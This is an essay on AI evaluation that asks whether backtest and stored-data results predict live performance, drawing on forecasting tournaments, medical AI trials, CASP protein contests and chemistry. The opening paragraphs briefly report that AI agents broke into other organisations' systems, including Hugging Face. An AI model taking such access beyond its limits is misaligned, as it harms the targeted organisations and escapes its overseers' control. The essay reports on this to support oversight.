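Outside evaluators need access before any of these tools can help them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz points out that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time.

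Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that giving evaluators access produces useful results. An evaluator with complete access can still choose a flattering metric after seeing the results, or test only what the company suggests. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. An evaluator who registers a plan has to answer both questions before getting any results.

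Registering a plan early does not help if the company under test has shaped it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But MINT Research reports that the scope the researchers had agreed with OpenAI beforehand excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Because the scope was fixed in advance and readers could see it, they knew what the investigation had left out, but they still did not learn how training had produced the behaviour.

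Companies can also influence a test by paying for it. AVERI took no payment for the Google pilot, and it refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. That policy will be hard to copy across the industry. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested paying for audits from a common industry fund, or letting companies pay for an auditor but not choose it. Under either arrangement, the auditor would have less to lose by registering in advance a pass mark that the company might miss.

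## Do scores on past questions hold for future ones?

An auditor can register a plan and follow it, yet still learn little about how a system will do next year if all the test questions come from last year. AI systems that forecast world events are a good test case because developers have scored them on both resolved questions and live ones, which have not yet been resolved. Paleka and colleagues regard live questions as the ideal test.

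Backtests showed AI systems matching the best human forecasters while the best systems were still clearly losing to people in live tournaments. In 2024 one system scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, against 0.0952 for the site's users as a group. It led only after its developers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the users', and the lead did not appear in an informal check on other questions. In 2025 a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two resolved rounds of the benchmark ForecastBench, against 0.111 for superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records). Its developers also tried it on 64 live questions, but these were too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than market prices.

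### Two live tests

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions with horizons from a week to ten years. Half are *market questions* from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The rest are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict deaths. Entrants submit probabilities by a due date, before anyone knows the outcomes, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers can't have leaked into a system's training data. A new system can't appear on the main leaderboard for 50 days.

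Entrants who join at different times answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those who got easier questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute corrects for this. On market questions, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the entrant's. If the market price implies a 70% chance of an event and the event happens, the market's score is 0.09. An entrant who said 80% scores 0.04, or −0.05 after the adjustment. A negative adjusted score means the entrant beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each entrant's skill together.

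Metaculus's tournament, FutureEval, avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 season, in which 173 AI systems (bots) competed on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters (Pros), whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site, answered 99 of these questions, picked at random from each week's set. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, so they may have had slightly fresher news, but they could not copy the Pros' forecasts because the Pros' tournament was private.

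Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so lucky guesses on the shared questions cannot get a bot onto the team. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team then scores 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. If *b* is 60% and *p* is 75%, the bot team scores −22. The forecasts are frozen, but developers may change their bots during the season.

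| FutureEval season | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. In spring 2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. By summer 2026 the average difference was negligible, although the interval is still consistent with either side leading by several points. Individual Pros did better than the team result suggests, since four of the ten beat every individual bot. The bot team's score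 also depends heavily on which bots are included, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### A human baseline from 2024

Superforecasters have answered ForecastBench questions only once, in July 2024, when 39 of them forecast a single set. The leaderboard has compared new systems with those forecasts ever since. On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

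Parity came sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's central estimate of May 2027. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had made that estimate a few months before by extending the trend, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but that does not prove that the systems match the superforecasters. Small samples can produce high p-values even when a real difference exists, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. To establish parity, the institute would have to specify in advance the largest difference it would still treat as equal accuracy.

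The institute cautioned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap. It concluded that the evidence fits parity better than a lead for AI. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment replied eight days after the announcement with *Not So Fast* (2026). It sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer. It objects that the systems keep improving while the human forecasts are a single snapshot, from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites a randomised trial in which teams did better than individuals. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the participants also had too many questions for the time allowed.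 About eight people answered each question, whereas Good Judgment uses at least sixteen for even a basic client job.

These are fair objections to calling the result a defeat of superforecasters at their best. FutureEval meets several of them, because its human forecasts are new each season and the Pros can discuss the questions. When Good Judgment replied in July, it could still point out that the Pros had led every Metaculus comparison by a large margin, but that margin had almost disappeared in the spring result, which Metaculus published in September. FutureEval's questions are short-term, though, and its Pros are not Good Judgment's teams. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, writing for Good Judgment, asks for a proper competition with regular updates, different time horizons and questions from real decision-makers.

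One advantage of a frozen baseline is that nobody can adjust the human forecasts to make AI look better or worse. But people's methods have also changed since 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top forecasters already use AI for research, so a new panel might beat the old one. Developers have also had two years to study the kinds of dataset question in ForecastBench, which the 2024 panel was seeing for the first time.

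### How unchanged forecasts lost almost five points

ForecastBench publishes its scores as a Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. For market questions, the formula is

index = 100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*)),

where *A* is the entrant's average adjusted score and *C* is the markets' average Brier score across the whole pool of resolved questions. The institute updates *C* as questions resolve. Dominus, a critic who recomputed the leaderboard from its public data and code, found that this changes the superforecasters' published result even though their forecasts stay the same. The analysis is in Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*.

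| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Markets' average Brier score (*C*) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, adjusted score (*A*) | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters, published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI entry, adjusted score (*A*) | about 0.002 | −0.022 |
| Best AI entry, published index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Between the two leaderboards, the AI side improved a lot and the superforecasters' forecasts stayed exactly as good. Yet the best AI entry's index rose by less than a point and the superforecasters' index fell. The newly resolved questions had been harder for the markets, and the larger *C* made every index lower than it would otherwise have been. This does not affect the ranking on a given day, because the same *C* applies to everyone, but it makes a chart of the index over time misleading.

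The superforecasters and the AI systems have also answered no market questions in common. Adjusting for difficulty fully corrects for this only if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, and Dominus found that it usually is not. Correcting for the uneven lead moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so it matters little here.

### Comparing entrants with the price they saw

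For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before the forecast due date. Good Judgment objects that a system can do well by repeating that price. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had itself reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

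Seeing the market price improves forecasts a great deal. Dominus compared runs of the institute's baseline models with and without it. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

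Copying the market can bring a system close to its accuracy but cannot explain a lead over it. In August 2026, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Each beat the market when tested alone, and the difference between their scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in either. However, Dominus tested 527 entries, and no lead over the market remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Of those entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market.

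Dominus overstates the result by describing those 442 as worse than the price they were given in the prompt. The adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news and has a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the price in the prompt. On the published index, 204 of 273 entries, still three quarters of the leaderboard, scored no higher than they would have by copying the older price. When Dominus asked about the choice of price, the institute replied that tournament entrants have tools, so the price on the due date is the right comparison.

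Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Superforecasters did better on the September 2025 cut, giving it a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. But a 92% forecast would have a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than theirs, and one such case cannot show who has better judgment.

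### Backtests beside live results

Backtests indicated that AI systems could forecast about as well as the best people. Live tests had confirmed this by 2026, but they showed AI systems reaching that level later than the backtests had. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team was still 20 points behind the Pros, the widest gap in the series. The backtests and the tournaments used different systems, so leakage may not explain the whole delay.

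Success in backtests sometimes carries over to live forecasting, as FutureSearch's lead in a live tournament suggests. Foresight-32B, a small model trained on past events, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions outside its training set, where lower is better, while a much larger model without that training scored 0.211. Foresight-32B later reached first place on a live sports leaderboard. But developers who do no backtesting have also done well in FutureEval, and nobody has measured how much backtesting improves live accuracy.

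Small gains are less dependable. Metaculus tuned a prompt to bring GPT-4.1's forecasts close to those of the site's users, and it brought them closer than the standard prompt did. But in the live tournament of autumn 2025, the tuned prompt earned 2.76 points per question, while the standard prompt earned 4.71. The reversal may be due to chance, since scores for such bots usually have a margin of error of three or four points either way, but the expected improvement did not appear.

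Live scores can also change soon after publication, because the first questions to resolve are few and mostly short-term. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by mid-April, but 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters by July. Even after the 50-day wait, only about 70% of those in the top quarter on market questions stay there, according to figures from the institute that Dominus cites.

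A good live result on one kind of question may not carry over to another. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, reported that on 20 August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer tournament, but he compared such results to exhibition matches. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

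### Anticipating new science

A large backtest found AI models weak at anticipating scientific discoveries. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, called CUSP, which contains 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The questions were of four types. Models had to judge whether an advance would happen by a given date, choose the method that would achieve it, propose a method of their own, or say when it would happen.

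The team tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1. It did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, any Gemini model, or specialised forecasting systems such as Cassi's. The results below cover advances made after each model's training cutoff.

| Task | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen by a given date? | 45.3% to 52.6% correct | 57.0% for always saying no |
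| Which of four methods will work? | 43.4% to 79.2% correct | 25% for guessing |
| Propose a method | 3.3 to 5.0 out of 10 | |
| When will it happen? | Median guess 4 to 26 months too late | |

GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing and proposing methods. The methods it proposed were usually feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what the scientists did. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have good knowledge of established science but are poor at predicting what comes next.

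On yes-or-no questions about advances from before its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 49.1% for later advances. Its score on past questions therefore held for future ones, but both scores were at chance. The difficulty of predicting the future cannot be the whole explanation for the low scores, because the model also scored at chance on results that were already public when its training ended.

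The way the team built the questions may be part of the reason. They started from advances that had happened and altered some of them to make false versions, so the right answer was yes for about 43% of the test's questions, even though few claims this specific come true on schedule. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of opioid drug strengthens pain relief in mice without increasing the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 reasonably answered no, because such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by that date, but the finding did appear.

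The finding that models guess too late has a similar weakness. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025 and the list of advances ends in March 2026, so any advance that took longer is missing. A forecaster whose dates were right on average for all the advances scientists were working towards would still look late on those that arrived by March. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the later advances would have scored 0.857 out of 1 on timing, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.270, but nobody could have known that average in August 2025.

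A prospective test would avoid both problems. The team has written some questions about events that had not yet happened, but it does not use them for scoring. One asked when an AI system would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use on which the record in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, and every model had predicted a later date. This fits the claim that models underestimate the pace of progress, but it is one case.

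The team also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background material. People were right on 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%. On the choice of method, people were right 67.0% of the time and GPT-4o 40.0%. The team recruited the participants after many of the advances had appeared and told them to skip any they recognised. The participants may still have learned a lot about the field by then, whereas GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how people would do against a current model.

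### Predicting which findings replicate

The Center for Open Science held three rounds of its competition to predict which published findings replicate. Each round used different claims, and the center reported the results of the last round in August 2026.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
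| Replication rate, top fifth of claims by predicted chance | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth | | 33% | 29% |

Every team in the second round beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, but in the third round seven of the fifteen teams did not.

Tyner looks for the reason by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

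Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that replicate. It was about 0.25 in every round because roughly half of them did, so the third set was not harder in that sense. Resolution, which measures how well a method separates claims that replicate from claims that don't, fell slightly. Calibration seems to have worsened more. Claims that the teams thought very likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The methods could still rank the claims to some extent, but a funder who relied on their probabilities would have been too confident in the highest-ranked claims.

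With only 41 claims, some of the decline may be chance. If a method's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 from claim to claim, its average has a standard error of about 0.03, enough to put a mediocre method on either side of 0.25. The teams also changed, as six of the fifteen were new. Tyner counts each team's best-performing model in each round, which favours teams that entered several. If each team had named one main model before the replications were scored, the number of teams that beat 0.25 would have been the same or lower.

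## Do results on stored data hold in hospitals, laboratories and firms?

The teams in the replication competition only had to submit probabilities. A hospital that installs a diagnostic system has to fit it into its staff's work, and results on stored data cannot show how well that will work. Yet hospitals often have little else to rely on when they choose a system.

### What American regulators accept

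*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. It found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life.

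Most of these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may never have had a clinical trial either. The FDA recommends prospective trials but doesn't require them, and insurers pay for cleared devices even without evidence that patients benefit. Companies therefore have little to gain by paying for a trial, and they risk a bad result.

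The figure of 34 may be too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues looked up the trial numbers from the FDA's summaries in only one registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. They would have missed trials registered only elsewhere and probably many that began after clearance. The figure may also be too high, because they classify four of the 34 trials as retrospective.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by 2023 and counts prospective data whether or not anyone registered a trial. The FDA's documents describe how the data were collected for only 305 devices. The data were retrospective for 252, prospective for 49 and a mixture for four. So at least 53 of the 691 devices, about 8%, had some prospective evidence. That is higher than the 2.5% figure, but only six devices had a randomised trial.

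### The Epic sepsis model

Developers usually begin by testing a system on part of their own data that they held back from training, which Fehr calls internal validation in *Evaluating the real-world impact & effectiveness of Health AI*. In external validation, they use a separate data set, for example from another hospital. Neither needs new patients, but the two can produce very different results.

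Epic, which makes software for patient records, built a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal validation. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of American hospitals deployed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

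Epic's model raised alerts for 18% of patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases. An alarm that picked the same share of patients at random would catch about 18% of cases. If 70 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the model would catch 23 of them and miss 47. It would raise alerts for 180 patients, and about seven in eight of those alerts would be false.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the model as an example of good test results that did not carry over to use. However, Wong's study was itself retrospective. It exposed the problem with data from outside the developer, and a hospital could have run the same check on its own records before switching the alerts on. The hospital could not have learned from old records whether nurses would keep responding to an alarm that is usually wrong, or whether patients would do better.

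### A trial with 93,326 chest X-rays

Answering such questions requires a trial. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report on LungIMPACT, a registered trial in five English hospital trusts. It tested qXR, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays and can move them to the front of the reporting queue. The two main outcomes were the number of days from the X-ray to a CT scan and to a diagnosis of lung cancer.

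The team based the trial's planned size on the second outcome. The median wait for a diagnosis in their earlier work was 63 days, and they wanted a 95% chance of detecting a reduction of 10 days. That required 265 people with lung cancer in each group. Only about 0.6% of people whom family doctors send for a chest X-ray have lung cancer, so the trial needed about 100,000 X-rays.

Recruitment ran from July 2023 to December 2024. Staff could see the program's marks on every X-ray, but the program reordered the queue only on days chosen at random at each site. The hospitals used the same version of the program throughout, and a statistician analysed the results without input from the investigators. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 people with lung cancer.

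| Median time from X-ray | Queue reordered | Usual queue | Ratio of average times (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

Reports came back 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get a scan, a diagnosis or treatment detectably sooner. If the team had been free to choose its main outcome afterwards, it could have picked the time to the report and announced a clear success. The paper presents that measure as a secondary outcome in its results, but it is not among the seven listed in its methods.

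Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals had too little capacity to act on the faster reports. In April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. In the team's earlier study, radiographers read each X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study had only 49 cancer cases, but unlike the use of qXR, it changed what happened after the X-ray. Testing qXR on stored X-rays could not have revealed the capacity problem, because stored X-rays contain no information about waits for CT scans.

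Woznitza and colleagues write that the trial showed conclusively that reordering the queue has no impact on either main outcome, the time to a CT scan or the time to diagnosis. This is fair for CT scans, where the interval is narrow. For diagnosis, the team had planned to detect a reduction of 10 days in 63, or 16%, and the interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The trial therefore does not quite rule out a 16% reduction, though it makes a 10-day reduction from a wait of 46 days unlikely.

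The team also made one choice after looking at the data. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, so the team repeated the analysis using only scans within 14 days of it, a limit set by reviewing cases. The median time to a scan was 8 days in both groups. Every version of the analysis gave the same answer, so the late choice did not affect the conclusion.

The version of qXR in the trial was at least 32 months old when the results appeared, and Qure.ai may have improved it since. But that version had already flagged 503 of the 558 cancers as abnormal in some way, so even a perfect version could have moved only 55 more to the front of the queue.

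An unplanned analysis suggests a different use for the program: prompting a second look at X-rays that it flags but the human report calls normal. Among people with cancer, 53 had such an X-ray, and their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the program and the report found something abnormal. But when experts reviewed cases because the program and the report disagreed, they rejected 11,284 of the 19,215 areas the program had marked as opacities. A new trial, with its own outcome fixed in advance, would need to test whether second looks help more people than they burden.

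### What else stored data leave out

*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reviews studies from ordinary doctors' practices. In one Australian study, among the 277 people with usable images, a glaucoma system detected 65% of cases and correctly cleared 94.6% of people without the disease. For a substantial proportion of the others, staff could not get an image that the system could analyse. Stored collections of eye images tend to hide this problem because they contain the images that staff managed to take.

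The review also describes two randomised trials with different results. In one, using AI to read heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In the other, a program searched health records for signs of dementia. Doctors newly diagnosed dementia in 10.3% of patients when they had the program and 12.4% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. When practices combined the program with a questionnaire for patients, the figure rose to 15.4%. A test on stored records would have given the program the same accuracy score with or without the questionnaire, because the program itself was the same.

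Even a benefit seen in trials may not improve patients' health. Fehr describes AI assistance in colonoscopy, which several randomised trials have tested. It helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but they also remove more harmless polyps. Its overall effect on health is still uncertain.

Trials of this kind take years. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for VITAL-MD, a Korean trial in which four hospitals started using a warning system one after another. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes LuAna, a trial of software for general practitioners in Brazil's public health system.

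| Trial | Approved, registered or activated | Collecting data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LungIMPACT | February 2023 (ethics approval) | July 2023 to December 2024, then follow-up to June 2025 | March 2026 |
| VITAL-MD | February 2025 (registration) | April 2025 to March 2026 | To be submitted in 2027 |
| LuAna | October 2024 (activation) | January to September 2026 | Expected January 2027 |

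Much of a trial's delay can come before the first patient enrols. A year after activation, only three of LuAna's 13 centres were ready to enrol. Such delays are a serious objection to requiring a trial for every new version of a device. A hospital could reasonably use its own records to reject bad systems quickly, as with Epic's, and save trials for claims that depend on how staff and patients respond.

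### Blind challenges in protein science

Structural biologists have a faster way to test methods on unpublished answers. They want to predict the shape into which a protein, a chain of amino acids, folds from the sequence of those acids. A contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested such predictions every two years since 1994.

Under the rules for CASP's seventeenth round (CASP, 2026), laboratories that expect to make a new structure public within months tell the organisers, who release the sequence but not the shape. Research groups submit their models, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures as they become available. Assessors cannot compete in the part they judge, and entrants may not contact them with questions.

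Predictions in CASP are fixed in advance, but the scoring is only partly fixed because assessors may add measures they consider appropriate. To limit the effect of these additions, they also apply the previous round's criteria where they can.

In the 2020 round of the CASP contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. Biologists had good reason to believe this result, the best known in the field, because AlphaFold2 could not have learned those structures from public data. Since then, CASP has been at least as useful for showing where similar methods fail. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 round, in which 110 groups from 22 countries competed on 101 targets.

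| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Mostly as close as experimental error allows, with almost no change since 2022 |
| Complexes of several proteins | Median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between them |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Even the most successful group scored poorly on three of eight |
| RNA | Almost always poor without a related structure to copy |

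In the CASP16 contest, deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than older methods, although some developers had claimed that it had solved the problem. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the protein complexes were very hard to predict, and that each group got only about a quarter of those right.

Entrants in a blind test may still be given part of the answer. In earlier rounds, the organisers told them how many copies of each protein a complex contained. A researcher with a new complex may not know this, so the earlier scores were for an easier task than the one many researchers face. In 2024 the organisers initially withheld these numbers, and many groups worked them out for about 70% of the targets.

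The latest round of CASP closed on 11 September 2026. Partway through, CASP listed 269 registered groups and 25,945 submissions. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes overall, and immune complexes such as antibodies bound to their targets. The supercomputer centre supplied the news, and the report gives ranks without accuracy scores, so first place for immune complexes could mean that the team has largely solved a problem that most groups failed to solve in 2024, or only that it failed less often than the others.

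CASP costs little compared with a clinical trial, because laboratories determine the structures for their own research. But the organisers can only use structures that laboratories are already solving. The last three published rounds contained only 15 test units from membrane proteins, too few to say much about that class. The difficulty of the targets also changes between rounds, as it does in forecasting tournaments. Some of the improvement on complexes between 2022 and 2024 may be due to easier targets. A group that misses the summer season has to wait two years for the next one.

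### Reusing old targets

Developers who do not want to wait for the next round of CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, can test a model on targets from past rounds. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang notes that general-purpose language models recently did better on early CASP targets than the best automated methods of that era, but those structures have been public for decades. After testing Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with checks for memorised answers, Ouyang argues that such models remember structures instead of working them out.

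*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that coding agents predict protein structures reasonably well when they are allowed to search databases of sequences and known structures, but that their accuracy drops sharply without the databases. Memory alone therefore cannot explain the agents' success on these targets, because a model that had memorised all the answers would not need to look anything up. However, neither memory nor a database search helps much with a protein that resembles nothing on record, and CASP finds today's methods weakest on such proteins.

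In a talk on RNA-Puzzles, a blind challenge in predicting RNA structures, Miao (2026) also treats leaked data as a real risk. An unpublished structure can still closely resemble one in the training data. Miao suggests sorting results by whether the method had learned from similar data and whether it used a known structure as a template. This would help show whether a high average comes mainly from familiar shapes.

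*Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark for language models, follows the principle of CASP and similar contests, but notes that each covers only a narrow set of properties. Success in one is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose model can predict experiments in other areas.

If no laboratory was already going to make a measurement, somebody has to pay for it. In Anthropic and Adaptyv's *Protein Design Competition*, held in the autumn of 2026, entrants designed new proteins with the help of AI. Because the properties of a newly designed protein aren't known, the sponsors offered more than $1 million to make and test over 5,000 designs in the laboratory, or roughly $200 per design.

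### Chemistry and the date on the data

Chemists have debated for longer than most whether tests on old data can replace tests on new data. They use models to predict a molecule's properties from its structure, and often test them on a randomly chosen part of their data that they set aside. Sheridan (2013) found that this method overestimated how well models would perform on new molecules, while setting aside whole classes of compounds underestimated it. Training on older molecules and testing on newer ones gave a result closer to that of a prospective test.

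Kearnes (2020), in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*, objected that even a split by date leaves out the setting in which chemists use a model. Once a laboratory adopts a model, it influences which molecules the chemists make next, and so affects the data used to test it. If a model ranks 1,000 candidates and the chemists make the top 20, they need to know how good those 20 are, but a test on stored data averages over molecules that other chemists chose for other reasons. The chemists may also reject some of the model's suggestions as too hard to make. Kearnes wanted prospective tests to account for such decisions, because another laboratory might decide differently and get a different result.

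"Prospective" sometimes describes a backtest, which uses data that already exist. *From Heuristics to Machine Learning* (2026), a study of molecules that act as tiny magnets, uses the word this way. The study trained a model on compounds published before a given year, tested it on those published that year, and repeated this for each year from 2013 to 2019. Average accuracy was 71%, five percentage points lower than when the compounds were split at random into training and test sets.

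Much of the gap may come from the small training sets of the early years, although the study attributes it to differences between older and newer compounds. The first model was trained on only 140 compounds and scored 56%, while the last was trained on 1,090 and scored 80%, above the random-split figure of about 76%.

*Step Change Improvement in ADMET Prediction with PotentialNet Deep Featurization* (2019) describes a test at the drug company Merck of two models that predict how the body absorbs, processes and gets rid of a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. One was a neural network called PotentialNet and the other was an older method called a random forest. The researchers trained both on Merck's measurements up to the end of August 2018, froze them in September, and then scored them on compounds that the company registered between November and the following February. The two-month gap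 made the test harder, because chemists' interests change and the new compounds may be less like the old ones.

Merck's chemists were testing new compounds in any case, so the main drawback was probably the wait of about five months. The team also had to accept small samples for some properties. It included every laboratory test with at least ten new compounds and measured agreement with R², which is 1 when predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. With ten compounds, an R² of 0.49 has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.85. A company could not tell from a single test of that size which of two models is better, so it would need to combine many tests or wait longer.

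The design also leaves Kearnes's objection partly unanswered. It shows how well frozen models predict results for the compounds that chemists made, but not whether chemists who follow the models find better drugs. Merck could have tested that by letting a model choose half of the compounds and chemists choose the other half, and by deciding how to measure a better drug before making any of them.

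### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Firms face a similar choice when they buy AI tools for programmers. In an invented example from Mondal and Bhardwaj, a company is considering an assistant for 5,000 engineers. The seller reports that the assistant solves 89% of benchmark problems and that users finish tickets 32% faster. In the usual evaluation, the company would decide to buy based on these figures alone.

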